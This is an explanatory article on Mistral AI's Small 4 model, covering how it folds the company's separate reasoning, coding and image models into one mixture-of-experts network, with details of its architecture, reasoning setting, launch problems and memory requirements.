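# Mistral Small 4: combining reasoning, coding and image input in one model

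## Mistral's separate models before March 2026

Mistral Small 4 is a large language model that the French company Mistral AI released on 16 March 2026. It answers questions, reasons through hard problems step by step, writes and fixes code, and accepts images as well as text. Mistral had previously offered a different model, or family of models, for each of these jobs. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) presents it as the company's first model to unify Magistral for reasoning, Pixtral for images and Devstral for coding. Later, the same announcement replaces Pixtral in this list with the ordinary Mistral Small, the company's fast general assistant. Either list is defensible because Mistral Small had by then accepted images for a year.

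### Some terms

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A model produces text one token at a time, and its *parameters* are the numbers that determine each choice. Mistral Small 3 has 24 billion (24B) parameters. A model's *context window* is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download its parameters and run it under a stated licence. Mistral released most of its small models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification and commercial use.

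Training begins with one very long pass over text, which produces a base model that is fluent but not yet very useful as an assistant. All later training is called *post-training*. The developer may give the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce its own answers and adjust the parameters to favour those that score highly (reinforcement learning).

Post-training can also produce a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025) describes such models as using more computing power at the time of use to improve accuracy. In a sample prompt that Mistral published with one version of Magistral, the task is to make 24 from 2, 5, 6 and 3, using each number exactly once. A reasoning model writes out combinations until it finds (6 ÷ 2) × (5 + 3), then replies. The user waits longer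 and pays for the extra tokens.

In *agentic coding*, the model works on software over many steps, opening files, calling tools, editing code, running the tests and reading the results. A *vision encoder* is the component that turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside text.

| Model | Released | Purpose | Size | Licence | Built on | Image input |
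|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | Sept 2024 | images | 12B + 0.4B encoder | Apache 2.0 | Mistral Nemo | yes |
| Pixtral Large | Nov 2024 | images | 123B + 1B encoder | research licence | Mistral Large 2 | yes |
| Mistral Small 3 | Jan 2025 | following instructions | 24B | Apache 2.0 | own base model | no |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | following instructions | 24B | Apache 2.0 | Small 3 | yes |
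| Mistral Small 3.2 | June 2025 | following instructions | 24B | Apache 2.0 | Small 3.1 | yes |
| Devstral Small 1.0 | May 2025 | agentic coding | 24B | Apache 2.0 | Small 3.1 | no |
| Magistral Small 1.0 | June 2025 | reasoning | 24B | Apache 2.0 | Small 3.1 | no |
| Magistral Small 1.2 | Sept 2025 | reasoning | 24B | Apache 2.0 | Small 3.2 | yes |
| Devstral 2 | Dec 2025 | agentic coding | 123B | modified MIT | not stated | no |
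| Devstral Small 2 | Dec 2025 | agentic coding | 24B | Apache 2.0 | not stated | yes |

### Pixtral and Mistral Small

Mistral released Pixtral 12B in September 2024. It trained a new vision encoder of 400 million parameters and joined it to a 12B language model based on Mistral Nemo, its earlier text model. According to Mistral AI's *Announcing Pixtral 12B* (2024), the encoder divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each square into one image token. A special token separates each row from the next and another marks the end of the image, so the model can distinguish a wide image from a tall one with the same number of squares. A screenshot of 1,024 by 768 pixels therefore becomes 64 × 48 = 3,072 image tokens plus 48 special tokens, in the same sequence as the words of the user's question.

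"Specialist" is a slightly misleading word for Pixtral 12B, which could also handle text and do some coding. Mistral meant it as a drop-in replacement for Nemo, with no loss on text, and in one demonstration it wrote the HTML for a web page from a picture of the page. It was a separate line because Mistral's other models of the time could not take images as input. Pixtral Large followed in November 2024. According to *Mistral's Vision-Language Contender*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it combined the 123B Mistral Large 2 with a vision encoder of one billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists Pixtral 12B under Apache 2.0 and Pixtral Large under the company's more restrictive research licence.

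Mistral Small 3, released on 30 January 2025, took only text. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025) describes it as a model for the "80%" of tasks that need a good grasp of language and instructions and a very fast reply. Mistral made it fast by giving it far fewer layers than competing models, which shortens the computation for each token. The company trained it without reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and offered it as a base on which others could build reasoning models. In the same post, Mistral promised "additional commercial models" for customers who needed specialised capabilities, such as code completion.

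Mistral added image input to the Small line less than two months later. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025), dated 17 March 2025, announces a model that understands images and has a context window of up to 128,000 tokens. The table in Mistral AI's *Mistral Models* lists image input for Small 3.1 but not for Small 3, and gives Small 3's context window as 32,000 tokens. Mistral now had an open general assistant that accepted images, as Pixtral did, and was twice the size of Pixtral 12B.

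Small 3.2, released in June 2025, changed much less. The description of Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, a compressed copy of the model, calls it a minor update. Small 3.2 followed precise instructions better, fell into endless repetition less often, and was more reliable at function calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software.

### Devstral and Magistral

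Mistral had sold coding models before Devstral. VentureBeat traces the line back to Codestral, a 22B model of May 2024 that was popular for generating and completing code. Mistral developed Devstral with the start-up All Hands AI. Writing for the start-up in *Devstral*, Xingyao Wang and Graham Neubig (2025) argued that typical language models were excellent at writing standalone functions but struggled with real software engineering, which requires placing a change within a large codebase, seeing how distant components depend on each other, and finding subtle bugs. Devstral was therefore trained on real GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that developers file against a project. It worked inside OpenHands, All Hands AI's program for coding agents, which supplied the tools and prompts.

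The first version of Devstral, released in May 2025 with 24B parameters, was fine-tuned from Small 3.1, which could process images. Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.0* states that Mistral removed the vision encoder before fine-tuning, and the only reason it gives is that Devstral, as a coding agent, works with text only. Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.1* repeats the statement about the encoder for the July update. Mistral AI's *Devstral Medium 1.0* (2025) describes the larger enterprise version, released the same day as the update, as a text model too.

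Magistral followed on 10 June 2025, in two sizes. Mistral released the 24B Magistral Small under Apache 2.0 and kept the more powerful Magistral Medium as an enterprise product (Mistral AI, *Magistral*, 2025). It trained Magistral Medium by applying reinforcement learning to its general model, Mistral Medium 3, and trained Magistral Small partly on Magistral Medium's written-out solutions. The technical paper, *Magistral* (2025), names Mistral Small 3 as Magistral Small's base model, while the download page, Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.0*, gives the more exact Mistral Small 3.1, version 2503. The paper may be using the general name for the Small 3 generation.

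Mistral recommended a system prompt for Magistral that told the model to first draft its thinking between two markers, casually and at any length, and then give the user a concise summary. This is a sensible default for mathematics problems but slow for simple factual questions. Mistral also warned that quality might fall beyond 40,000 tokens and advised users to set the limit there, although the model could nominally take 128,000.

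Mistral made Devstral Small and Magistral Small by post-training the same model separately, for coding and for reasoning respectively. The two had the same number of parameters and the same licence.

### One bug, three models

Suppose a web shop customer sends in a screenshot of a basket with two €50 items, a voucher for 10% off, and a total of €81 instead of €90. To fix this, someone has to read the figures in the image, realise that the shop has applied the voucher twice (100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81), find the two places in the code that apply it, delete one, and run the tests.

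In the summer of 2025, the natural way to do this with Mistral's open models was to use three of them. Small 3.1 or 3.2 could read the screenshot. Magistral could work out the cause from a written description of the picture, and Devstral could search the code and repair it, but both accepted only text. Mistral also advertised Magistral for software development, and a bug this simple might not need a reasoning model at all. With a harder bug, the user had to pass text from one model to the next, and the other two would not receive any detail that the first left out of its description, such as a currency setting in the corner of the screen.

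Wang and Neubig report that Devstral and Small 3.1 cost the same on Mistral's paid service, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. However, people who ran the models on their own machines were limited by memory. Mistral advertised each of these 24B models as small enough for a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to four bits per parameter, each model takes up about 12 gigabytes, so three need about 36 and do not fit on the card together.

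At least one user found a partial workaround for Devstral's lack of image input. In *Devstral Small with VISION support*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ngxson attached the vision encoder from Mistral Small to Devstral and reported that the result worked "out-of-the-box" in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. This is plausible because Devstral descended from a model that Mistral had trained to work with such an encoder. The page includes a demonstration but no scores, so it is unclear how well the modified model read screenshots. It does suggest that Mistral had left image input out of the coding model and could restore it with fairly little effort.

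### Image input returns to the specialists

Mistral added image input to Magistral first, in September 2025. Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.2* builds on Small 3.2 and lists as a change from version 1.1 that the model "now has a vision encoder", so earlier releases had none. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, noted that Mistral described the new versions of Magistral Small and Medium as "minor updates", although they let previously text-only reasoning models reason about images.

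Devstral followed in part on 9 December 2025. Mistral AI's *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025) announces the 123B Devstral 2 and the 24B Devstral Small 2, both with a context window of 256,000 tokens, but does not say which base models they came from. Devstral Small 2 accepts images. Mistral lists Devstral 2 as text-to-text, and a user complained on Hugging Face's *Devstral-2-123B-Instruct-2512* page that its system prompt described it as having vision although the download contained no vision encoder. Devstral Small 2 kept the Apache 2.0 licence. Devstral 2 came under a modified MIT licence that withdraws all rights from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million, a change Willison (2025) quotes with some distaste in *Devstral 2*.

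This reduced the number of models needed for the web shop's bug from three to two. Devstral Small 2 could process the screenshot and repair the code, but it could not reason at length first. The hosting company mittwald notes in its customer documentation (*Devstral-Small-2-24B-Instruct-2512*) that the model does not support thinking or reasoning. Magistral Small 1.2 could process the screenshot and reason about it, but Mistral had not built it for extended work in a codebase.

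Mistral combined these abilities gradually, at least for image input. By the time it announced Small 4 in March 2026, all three of its current 24B lines already accepted images, so there was little reason to keep Pixtral as a separate product. Reasoning and agentic coding were still in separate models, which Mistral launched apart from its general ones. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), which presented a new general-purpose family, came out only a week before Devstral 2. The new step in Small 4 was to put long reasoning, agentic coding and quick direct answers into one set of weights, and to let the user choose for each request whether the model should reason first.

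## Why Mistral combined them, in its own words

Mistral talked publicly about combining its models three times in under seven weeks. Timothée Lacroix, its chief technology officer, discussed bringing separate lines of work together in a podcast interview in February 2026. Mistral announced Small 4 on 16 March, and another podcast published an interview with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, on 30 March. The announcement explains why customers would want a combined model, while Lacroix and Lample, both co-founders, say more about how Mistral organises its research.

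### Fewer models to deploy

In the announcement, Mistral AI writes that users no longer need to choose between a fast instruct model, a reasoning engine and a multimodal assistant, which accepts images as well as text. The company says users can have a chat assistant and a coding agent in the same model, with "no need to switch between specialized models".

The announcement does not explain why choosing is such a burden, but Lacroix had done so a month earlier in The MAD Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley* (2026). At Mistral, separate teams work on code, instruction following and the behaviour that companies want. Lacroix said their work eventually has to be combined because customers dislike having to deploy five models to get their job done. Mistral installs its software wherever the customer's data already is, which may be on the customer's own machines. Every additional model there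 takes up memory and needs maintenance. When a new model comes out, Lacroix said, the customer creates a new agent, runs it on the old inputs and checks that nothing has broken before putting it into use.

A customer who pays for Mistral's hosted service has less to gain, since switching models there mostly means changing a name in the request. Small 4 also costs more per token than Devstral and Small 3.1 did in 2025. Mistral announced it at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which is 50% more for input and twice as much for output. However, the hosted customer no longer has to decide which model should get each request or, in a case like the web shop's bug, pass text from one model to the next.

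Lacroix also gave a reason to do with training. Reinforcement learning first proved useful for reasoning, where models learned to write better intermediate steps because these led to better results. In Lacroix's view, teaching a model to call tools is essentially the same, because the developer is still optimising the final output. Lacroix therefore expected the training of these skills to converge, in models that would sometimes reason at length, sometimes briefly and sometimes not at all. If that is right, training Magistral and training Devstral were two parts of the same problem. Lacroix added that a model that handles files well is also useful outside coding, for example in reasoning about a company's knowledge.

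Lacroix's argument is the most interesting technical one in the three accounts. But he was describing a trend, a month before the release, and his argument does not establish how Mistral trained Small 4.

### One team for each skill

In Latent Space's *Mistral* (2026), a host asked Lample what was small about a model that would not fit on a laptop. Lample replied that the name refers to active parameters, the ones the model uses for any one token. Small 4 has 119 billion parameters in total and uses about 6 billion for each token. Lample conceded that Mistral could have called it Medium.

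Lample then said that a team at Mistral builds a model for one capability, and when that capability is mature enough, Mistral merges it into the main model. Devstral and Magistral came from different teams, Pixtral was also a separate model, and Small 4 was the first model to combine all three. Lacroix had described the same process in February, saying that Mistral explores a direction, gets a first model out, and then integrates the capability into the "trunk", the main model it uses for everything else.

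On this account, the specialist models of 2024 and 2025 were partly a stage of development that Mistral also released. The dates are consistent with this. The general Small line gained image input six months after Pixtral 12B, reasoning nine months after the first Magistral, and agentic coding ten months after the first Devstral. But Lample was describing the method afterwards, and may have made it sound tidier than it was. In January 2025, Mistral promised additional commercial models for customers with specialised needs, which seems more like a plan for a lasting product range.

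Lample said that Mistral had not had time to merge everything into Small 4 in time for the release. He apparently gave function calling as an example, though the machine-made transcript garbles the words, and said a later model would be much better at it. The contents of Small 4 therefore depended on the release date as well as on what Mistral thought belonged together.

Lample wants to add more coding and reasoning ability next, along with legal work and computer-aided design. In Lample's view, general models tend to be poor at the last two because developers do not prioritize them and there are few benchmarks to compete on. The fix, which Lample does not consider hard, is to find suitable data, process it and include it.

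### Where a small model is enough

Mistral does not intend to merge everything. When the hosts asked where the merging would end, Lample gave the example of transcription. He said a large model makes no sense there because a model of one to three billion parameters would perform essentially as well and cost far less.

Lample had come on the podcast to launch Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model. Mistral AI lists its three components at 3.4 billion, 390 million and 300 million parameters, so Small 4 is about 29 times as large. The difference in size matters more for memory than for computation, because Small 4 uses only a twentieth of its parameters for each token. But memory alone can determine which model a customer can use. Lample mentioned one who wanted a model of about three billion parameters that could process audio and call functions inside a car, without an internet connection.

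Lacroix made a similar point on The MAD Podcast about optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into text. Extracting the text with a small OCR model and passing it to another system is sometimes much cheaper than running the whole document through a large multimodal model.

These arguments suited the products that Mistral was promoting at the time. The announcement promoted a general model, while Lample was launching a specialised one. Lample also spoke at length about Forge, Mistral's platform for training models on a customer's own data, and said that fine-tuning could sometimes make a customer's application ten times cheaper to run. Mistral sells general, specialised and customised models, so it has a commercial reason to praise each. But the arguments for general and specialised models are compatible, and Lacroix had made both in a single interview before either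 launch.

### When to combine and when to separate

Together, Lacroix's and Lample's remarks imply that it makes sense to combine skills when a single request is likely to need several of them, and to keep a separate model when a small one can do a single job just as well, though neither puts it this way.

Reasoning fits the rule best. People almost always want it for a result, such as a solved equation or a repaired program, and whether long reasoning helps depends on the request. Agentic coding fits nearly as well, since a job like fixing the web shop's bug also requires image input and reasoning. Code completion is different, because the model only has to suggest the next few lines quickly while somebody types. Mistral AI's *Models* has a separate entry for Codestral, its model for code completion, and the announcement does not name Codestral among the merged models.

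Lacroix said in February, before Small 4, that all of Mistral's main models could already understand images and reason about them. Images were an easy case because a picture is usually material for another task, such as finding a bug or explaining a chart, so there is seldom much point in sending it to a model that only handles images.

Some document work needs only OCR, such as extracting the text of a million scanned forms for an insurer. Checking whether a table in a contract contradicts one of its clauses takes both image understanding and reasoning. Mistral advertises Small 4 for document understanding but has also kept its OCR line, releasing a new version in June 2026.

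The rule works least well for speech. Transcribing a recorded meeting is a single job, so a small model is the obvious choice. Answering a difficult question asked aloud requires both speech and reasoning, so the rule would favour one model. Yet the example on Mistral AI's website chains three models: Voxtral Realtime transcribes the question, another language model works out a response, and Voxtral TTS speaks it. The middle model receives only the words, so it may miss the customer's sarcasm, much as Devstral would have missed a detail that nobody copied from the screenshot.

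Lample left open whether to use a chain of models or a single one. The long-term aim is a system that can listen and speak at the same time, but Mistral decided to improve each audio skill separately before combining them. Mistral seems to keep transcription separate because of cost, perhaps permanently, while spoken conversation may be separate only because it is not ready.

Readiness also helps explain Leanstral, which Mistral released on the same day as Small 4. Leanstral writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* lists Small 4 as its base model and classifies Leanstral as a "Specialized Model". Since Mistral built Leanstral on the large model, it is hard to argue that it kept proof writing separate because a small one was enough. Lample told Latent Space that a small team was working on formal proofs and that very few people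 write them, which sounds like the capability was still exploratory.

The rule therefore needs the condition that a skill joins the main model only once it is mature. Without that condition, the rule also cannot explain the timing of Small 4, since fixing the web shop's bug would have required the same three skills in 2025, when Mistral kept them in separate models. But the condition makes the rule rather hard to refute, because Mistral decides when a skill is mature, and neither Lacroix nor Lample named a test for it.

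### What Mistral means by "merging"

Lacroix and Lample direct this work and gave matching accounts of it, so they are good sources on what Mistral wanted and how its teams operate. But even a mature capability can get worse when it is added to the main model, and they are much weaker sources on whether Small 4 codes as well as Devstral or reasons as well as Magistral.

Mistral's texts differ on which models it merged. Besides the two lists in the announcement, the model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, names three families: Instruct, Reasoning ("previously called Magistral") and Devstral. NVIDIA's version of the card, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026), names the same three. The documentation page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* (2026), lists instruct, reasoning and coding capabilities. Lample mentioned the general model, Devstral, Magistral and Pixtral. The cards omit Pixtral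 but still say that Small 4 accepts images. The lists are best taken as descriptions of what Small 4 replaces, not as records of which models went into it.

"Merging" is equally vague and could mean weight averaging, distillation, training one model on several teams' pooled data, or a mix of these. Mistral cannot have simply averaged its released 24B specialists to make Small 4, because averaging requires models of the same shape. Lample's remark about finding legal data and including it suggests pooled data, but he was talking about future additions.

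There appears to be no technical report on Small 4, and neither interview gives the recipe. Magistral, by contrast, had a detailed paper, which Lample cited to Latent Space as an example of Mistral's openness because it reported failures as well as successes. But Mistral AI's *Does Mistral disclose its training datasets?* states that the datasets and the "training logic" remain proprietary, to protect intellectual property and maintain model quality. NVIDIA's card lists the training data as text and images, but marks its collection, labelling and properties as "Undisclosed". Mistral also withheld details about the earlier Mistral Medium 3. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* on that model gave the company no points for disclosing how it acquired its data, how much it used or how much computing the final training run took.

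The EU's AI Act has led to a little more disclosure, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 such summaries, gives the one for Small 4 a C for both transparency and usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. In its summary for a smaller model, Ministral 3 3B, Mistral AI (2026) names Mistral Small 3.1 as a model on which Ministral depends, and puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Such details help trace a model's origins. But the summary has to cover only the training content, so a developer can complete it in full without explaining how it combined separate skills in one model.

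## What the released model shows: architecture, image input, reasoning setting and hardware

Mistral has not explained how it trained Small 4, but it released the weights and the settings needed to run them, so anyone can examine the model's structure and confirm that the same weights handle every request. A company selling a single service could instead quietly forward coding questions to one set of weights and mathematics to another. In Small 4, a short piece of text in the prompt switches between the model's two modes.

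### One token through the network

Small 4 is a *mixture of experts*, a model that passes each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Mistral's 24B models are instead *dense*, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Small 4's dimensions appear in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration*, a documentation page for software that fine-tunes the model.

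If the word "voucher" in a request about the web shop's bug is a single token, Small 4 looks it up in a table with one row for each of the 131,072 tokens in its vocabulary and gets a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector then goes through 36 layers, each with two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector can reflect that this voucher is for 10% off and that the total is wrong. The expert part then processes the vector without adding more information from other tokens.

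Each layer has 128 experts and a router, a small matrix that scores every expert for this particular vector. Only the four experts with the highest scores process it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that these four have 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 of the total score. The network rescales the shares so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and adds the experts' outputs in those proportions. As vLLM's *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* notes in its guide to running the model, there is also one shared expert, which processes every token. If x is the vector, S the shared expert and E₁ to E₄ the selected ones, the expert part computes

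S(x) + 0.50 E₁(x) + 0.25 E₂(x) + 0.15 E₃(x) + 0.10 E₄(x).

The next layer has its own router, which selects from a separate set of 128 experts. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each of the 131,072 tokens that could come next.

Each expert consists of three 4,096-by-2,048 matrices, with about 25 million parameters in total. This size and the model's other dimensions determine how many parameters the language model stores and how many it uses for one token.

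| Part | Stored (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 selectable experts in each layer | 115.96 | 3.62 |
| Shared expert in each layer | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Attention | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Routers | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Input table and output matrix | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Total | 118.97 | 6.63 |

Dell's hosted copy of Mistral's model card gives the total as 119.4 billion parameters. The vision encoder, which the table leaves out, probably accounts for the remaining 0.4 billion, since Pixtral 12B's encoder was that size.

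Mistral has published three figures for the model's active parameters. The announcement gives 6 billion, or 8 billion "including embedding and output layers", while the model card and documentation give 6.5 billion. The 36 layers use 5.56 billion parameters per token, which rounds to 6. Adding the input table and the output matrix gives 6.63 billion, close to the model card's 6.5. The model reads only one row of the input table for each token, so 6.1 billion better reflects the work done per token. Even adding the whole vision encoder brings the total to only about 7 billion, so the announcement's 8 billion is probably a mistake or a very loose rounding. The best single figure is about 6.5 billion, or 5.5% of the parameters the model stores.

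### Why the experts are not the old specialists

The router selects experts separately for every token in every layer, so a 500-token answer involves 18,000 selections. The network has 4,608 selectable experts, each about a thousandth the size of Magistral Small. No single expert is Magistral or Devstral, and the router does not send whole requests to one or the other.

The old specialists also have the wrong shape to be split up and reused as experts in Small 4. One of Mistral's 24B coding models uses vectors of 5,120 numbers, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, while an expert in Small 4 accepts vectors of 4,096.

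A router learns which experts to select during training, without anyone assigning the experts roles. Its scores are arbitrary at first, and training adjusts them together with the experts, because both affect how well the network predicts the next token. Some experts may well process more code than prose, which someone with the weights could check by recording the routers' selections on different kinds of text. Such a pattern would result from training and would not mean that Mistral had installed a coding model in one part of the network.

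The reasoning setting is part of the prompt, so it can change the vectors of later tokens through attention, and a router may then send those tokens to different experts. The setting does not itself select a group of experts. The same experts are available in both modes, and each token takes the same amount of computation.

### From a screenshot to tokens

Small 4 follows Pixtral's design for processing images, although the model card leaves Pixtral out of its list of merged families. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model* describes the complete model as a Pixtral vision encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output, and the language network. Small 4 divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, whereas Pixtral 12B used patches of 16 by 16, so Mistral did not reuse the Pixtral 12B encoder unchanged.

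vLLM gives the image size as 1,540 by 1,540 pixels. Each side therefore has 1,540 ÷ 14 = 110 patches, and the whole image has 110 × 110 = 12,100. If all of them reached the language network, one picture would fill nearly 5% of the context window.

A test model on Hugging Face shows that Small 4 combines image patches before they reach the language network. A user built the test model from Small 4's released configuration, shrank it for debugging, and printed its structure. In this miniature, the encoder's vectors have 64 numbers. A "patch merger" between the encoder and the language network takes in 256 numbers and returns 64, so it combines the vectors of four patches into one. If it merges blocks of two by two, the grid shrinks to 55 by 55, and 3,025 image tokens reach the language network. Two more matrices convert each token to the length of a word's vector.

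Pixtral 12B also used a special token at the end of each row. If Small 4 does the same, the image takes up 3,080 tokens. At Mistral's price of $0.15 per million input tokens, a dollar pays for more than 2,000 such images.

A screenshot of 1,024 by 768 pixels takes up 3,072 image tokens in Pixtral 12B but only about 1,000 in Small 4, because each Small 4 token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, about three times the area of a Pixtral token. A model trained this way may still read small print perfectly well, but this would need to be tested.

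The image tokens then join the same sequence as the user's words. When a message contains one picture and one piece of text, Mistral's template puts the picture first, whichever order the user sent them in. The image tokens pass through the same 36 layers and the same routers as the text tokens. In the web shop example, the model can therefore still use the currency setting in the corner of the screenshot while it reads the code.

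Mistral's sample requests also combine these skills. In one, which uses instruct mode, the user sends a picture of equations with a calculator tool and asks for the results. In another, which uses reasoning mode, the user sends a screenshot of a video game battle and asks the model to weigh the possible moves. Mistral AI's model card includes the code for both requests but not the model's replies, so the samples show what inputs the model accepts but not how well it handles them.

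### The reasoning setting

A developer chooses the mode with the request field reasoning_effort, which can be "none" or "high". Before the model receives the request, a program called a chat template converts it into one text, with special tokens marking where each part begins and ends. A copy of Small 4's template is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *mistral-small-4 / chat_template.jinja*.

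The template writes the system prompt first, then descriptions of any tools, then a short block of settings that states the reasoning effort, and finally the conversation. Mistral describes the reasoning effort as "configurable", but this release only allows reasoning to be on or off. If a request leaves the field out, the template fills in "none". If the request contains an unsupported value, such as "medium", the template stops with an error and the model does not run.

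Small 4 learned in post-training to respond to the block of settings. With "high", it writes its reasoning between two special markers and then gives the answer. With "none", it answers directly. The template does not write the opening marker, so the model has to start its reasoning itself. Like other learned behaviour, this could occasionally fail.

Magistral relied on its system prompt for reasoning instead. On the model's Hugging Face page, *Magistral Small 2506*, Mistral strongly recommended the prompt it had used during reinforcement learning. Developers who replaced it with their own instructions risked weakening the reasoning. Small 4 has a separate place in the text for the reasoning setting, so developers can use the system prompt for other things.

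The software that runs the model has to separate the reasoning from the answer, which it does with a *parser* that looks for the two markers. In a simple example documented in vllm-mlx's *mistral parser*, "Let me analyze this..." appears between the markers and "The answer is 42." follows them. The parser returns the two sentences in separate fields. If it finds no markers, it treats the whole text as the answer. vLLM names the fields "reasoning" and "content", so an application can show the answer and hide the reasoning.

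SGLang is another program for running models, and its guide, *Mistral Small 4*, gives an example of the result. The request is to calculate 17 × 23 + 144 / 12, with the effort set to "high". In the reasoning field, the model splits 17 × 23 into 340 + 51 = 391, works out 144 / 12 = 12, and adds them to get 403. In the answer field, it repeats the same three steps and puts 403 in a box. A developer can ask the same question in instruct mode by changing only "high" to "none". The reasoning field then stays empty and any working has to appear in the answer itself, which would probably be enough for a sum this easy.

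| | Instruct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning_effort | "none", or left out | "high" |
| Text the model writes | answer | reasoning between two markers, then answer |
| Recommended temperature | 0.0 to 0.7, depending on the task | 0.7 |
| Style, according to Mistral | like Mistral Small 3.2 | as long-winded as earlier Magistral models |

*Temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the model always takes the most likely token, which suits a task such as copying figures from a form. Mistral recommends 0.7 for reasoning, the same value as for Magistral Small. A copy of the early model card kept by Unsloth, a company that publishes modified versions of open models, uses 0.1 in its sample request for reasoning about the video game. The later card changes this to 0.7 and adds a list of recommended settings.

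Switching from "none" to "high" in the middle of a long conversation takes more computation than switching between conversations, because the settings block is near the start. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a conversation so that they do not have to repeat them at every turn. These stored results are valid only as long as the text before them stays the same. When the user changes the setting, the block changes, and the server has to process everything after it again.

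A limit on output length also leaves less room for the answer when reasoning is on, because the reasoning counts towards it. vLLM's sample request sets the limit at 4,096 tokens. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the user gets no answer.

### Problems at launch

When Willison tried the model through Mistral's paid service on 16 March, he could not find instructions for setting the reasoning effort in the documentation. Mistral had added a page about it by 23 March. He asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and it drew the bicycle upside down and the pelican as a set of grey curves. He was presumably using instruct mode by default, so the drawing is weak evidence of how the model performs with reasoning switched on.

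For people who ran the model themselves, the version of vLLM available at the time did not handle Small 4's tool calls and reasoning correctly. According to the early model card copied by Unsloth, Mistral offered a ready-made installation with its own fixes and expected vLLM to adopt them within one to two weeks. vLLM now recommends version 0.20.0 or later, because earlier releases load the model but have trouble separating its tool calls and reasoning from the rest of its output. Transformers, a widely used library for running models, could not yet load the weights in Mistral's 8-bit format. The card included code that expanded them to 16 bits, which doubles the memory they need.

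A user later reported on vLLM's user forum that Small 4 worked only with image processing turned off. A reply called this a known fault in vLLM versions 0.22.1 and 0.23.0 and suggested going back to an older version.

These problems make results from the first weeks less reliable, especially those from people who ran Small 4 on their own machines. A tester whose parser failed to recognise a tool call would have seen the coding agent fail and might have blamed the model, although none of these problems is a defect in the weights.

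Comparisons between programs can also mislead, because two people who run the same model with default settings may be testing different reasoning modes. LM Studio, a desktop application for running models locally, defaults to "high" reasoning effort, whereas Mistral's template defaults to "none".

### Memory

A parameter stored in 8 bits takes up one byte, so three 24-billion-parameter specialist models need about 72 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and Small 4 needs about 119 GB. All three specialists would just fit on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB, with little memory left for running them, while Small 4 needs two H100s.

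All of Small 4's parameters have to stay in memory, even though each token uses only a fraction of them, because the next token may need different experts. On a busy server, most experts are in use most of the time. If the routers selected experts at random, 32 tokens processed together would use 64% of a layer's experts, and 128 tokens would use 98%. Small 4 does save arithmetic, since it computes with 6.5 billion parameters per token, about 27% of what each of the specialists uses.

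Small 4 is a fairly attractive replacement for an organisation that kept all three specialists running. It needs 47 GB more memory, but it does about a quarter of the computation per token and removes the need to pass text between models. The comparison with three specialists makes Small 4 look slightly better than it should, because by December 2025 Devstral Small 2 and Magistral Small 1.2 could together handle the web shop's bug with only 48 GB.

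Someone who uses only one specialist, and might not want the other skills, needs much more memory for Small 4, 119 GB instead of 24. With 4 bits per parameter the figures are 60 and 12 GB, so a developer with one RTX 4090 can run Devstral Small but not Small 4. That card can also run the other specialists if they are loaded one at a time, though this is slow. Tessl (2026), a company that makes tools for software developers, argued the day after the release that a dedicated coding or reasoning model can still be more predictable or better tuned for its task. It offered no measurements, but the difference in memory remains whether or not Tessl is right about quality.

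Long conversations need more memory because the server stores some numbers for every earlier token in every layer, so that attention can use them again. The 24B coding model described above stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. Small 4 stores 320 because it uses *latent attention*, which compresses them. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* names latent attention and the mixture of experts as two key techniques behind the efficiency of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, and Small 4 uses both.

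At 16 bits per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 16.4 GB in the coding model and 2.3 GB in Small 4. With one such conversation, the coding model needs far less memory in total (40 GB against 121). With seven at the same time, it needs about 139 GB and Small 4 about 135. Servers that split Small 4 over two GPUs may keep a copy of each conversation's data on both, in which case Small 4 would need less memory only with nine or more conversations. Coding agents often have long contexts because they read many files, so a company with a dozen programmers could save memory with Small 4 even if they used it only for coding.

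Mistral AI also publishes a 4-bit version, which is about 60 GB according to SGLang and runs only on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. Mistral AI recommends the 8-bit version for the best accuracy and warns of lower performance on long contexts with the 4-bit version. This is unfortunate because Small 4's way of storing earlier tokens helps most with long contexts.

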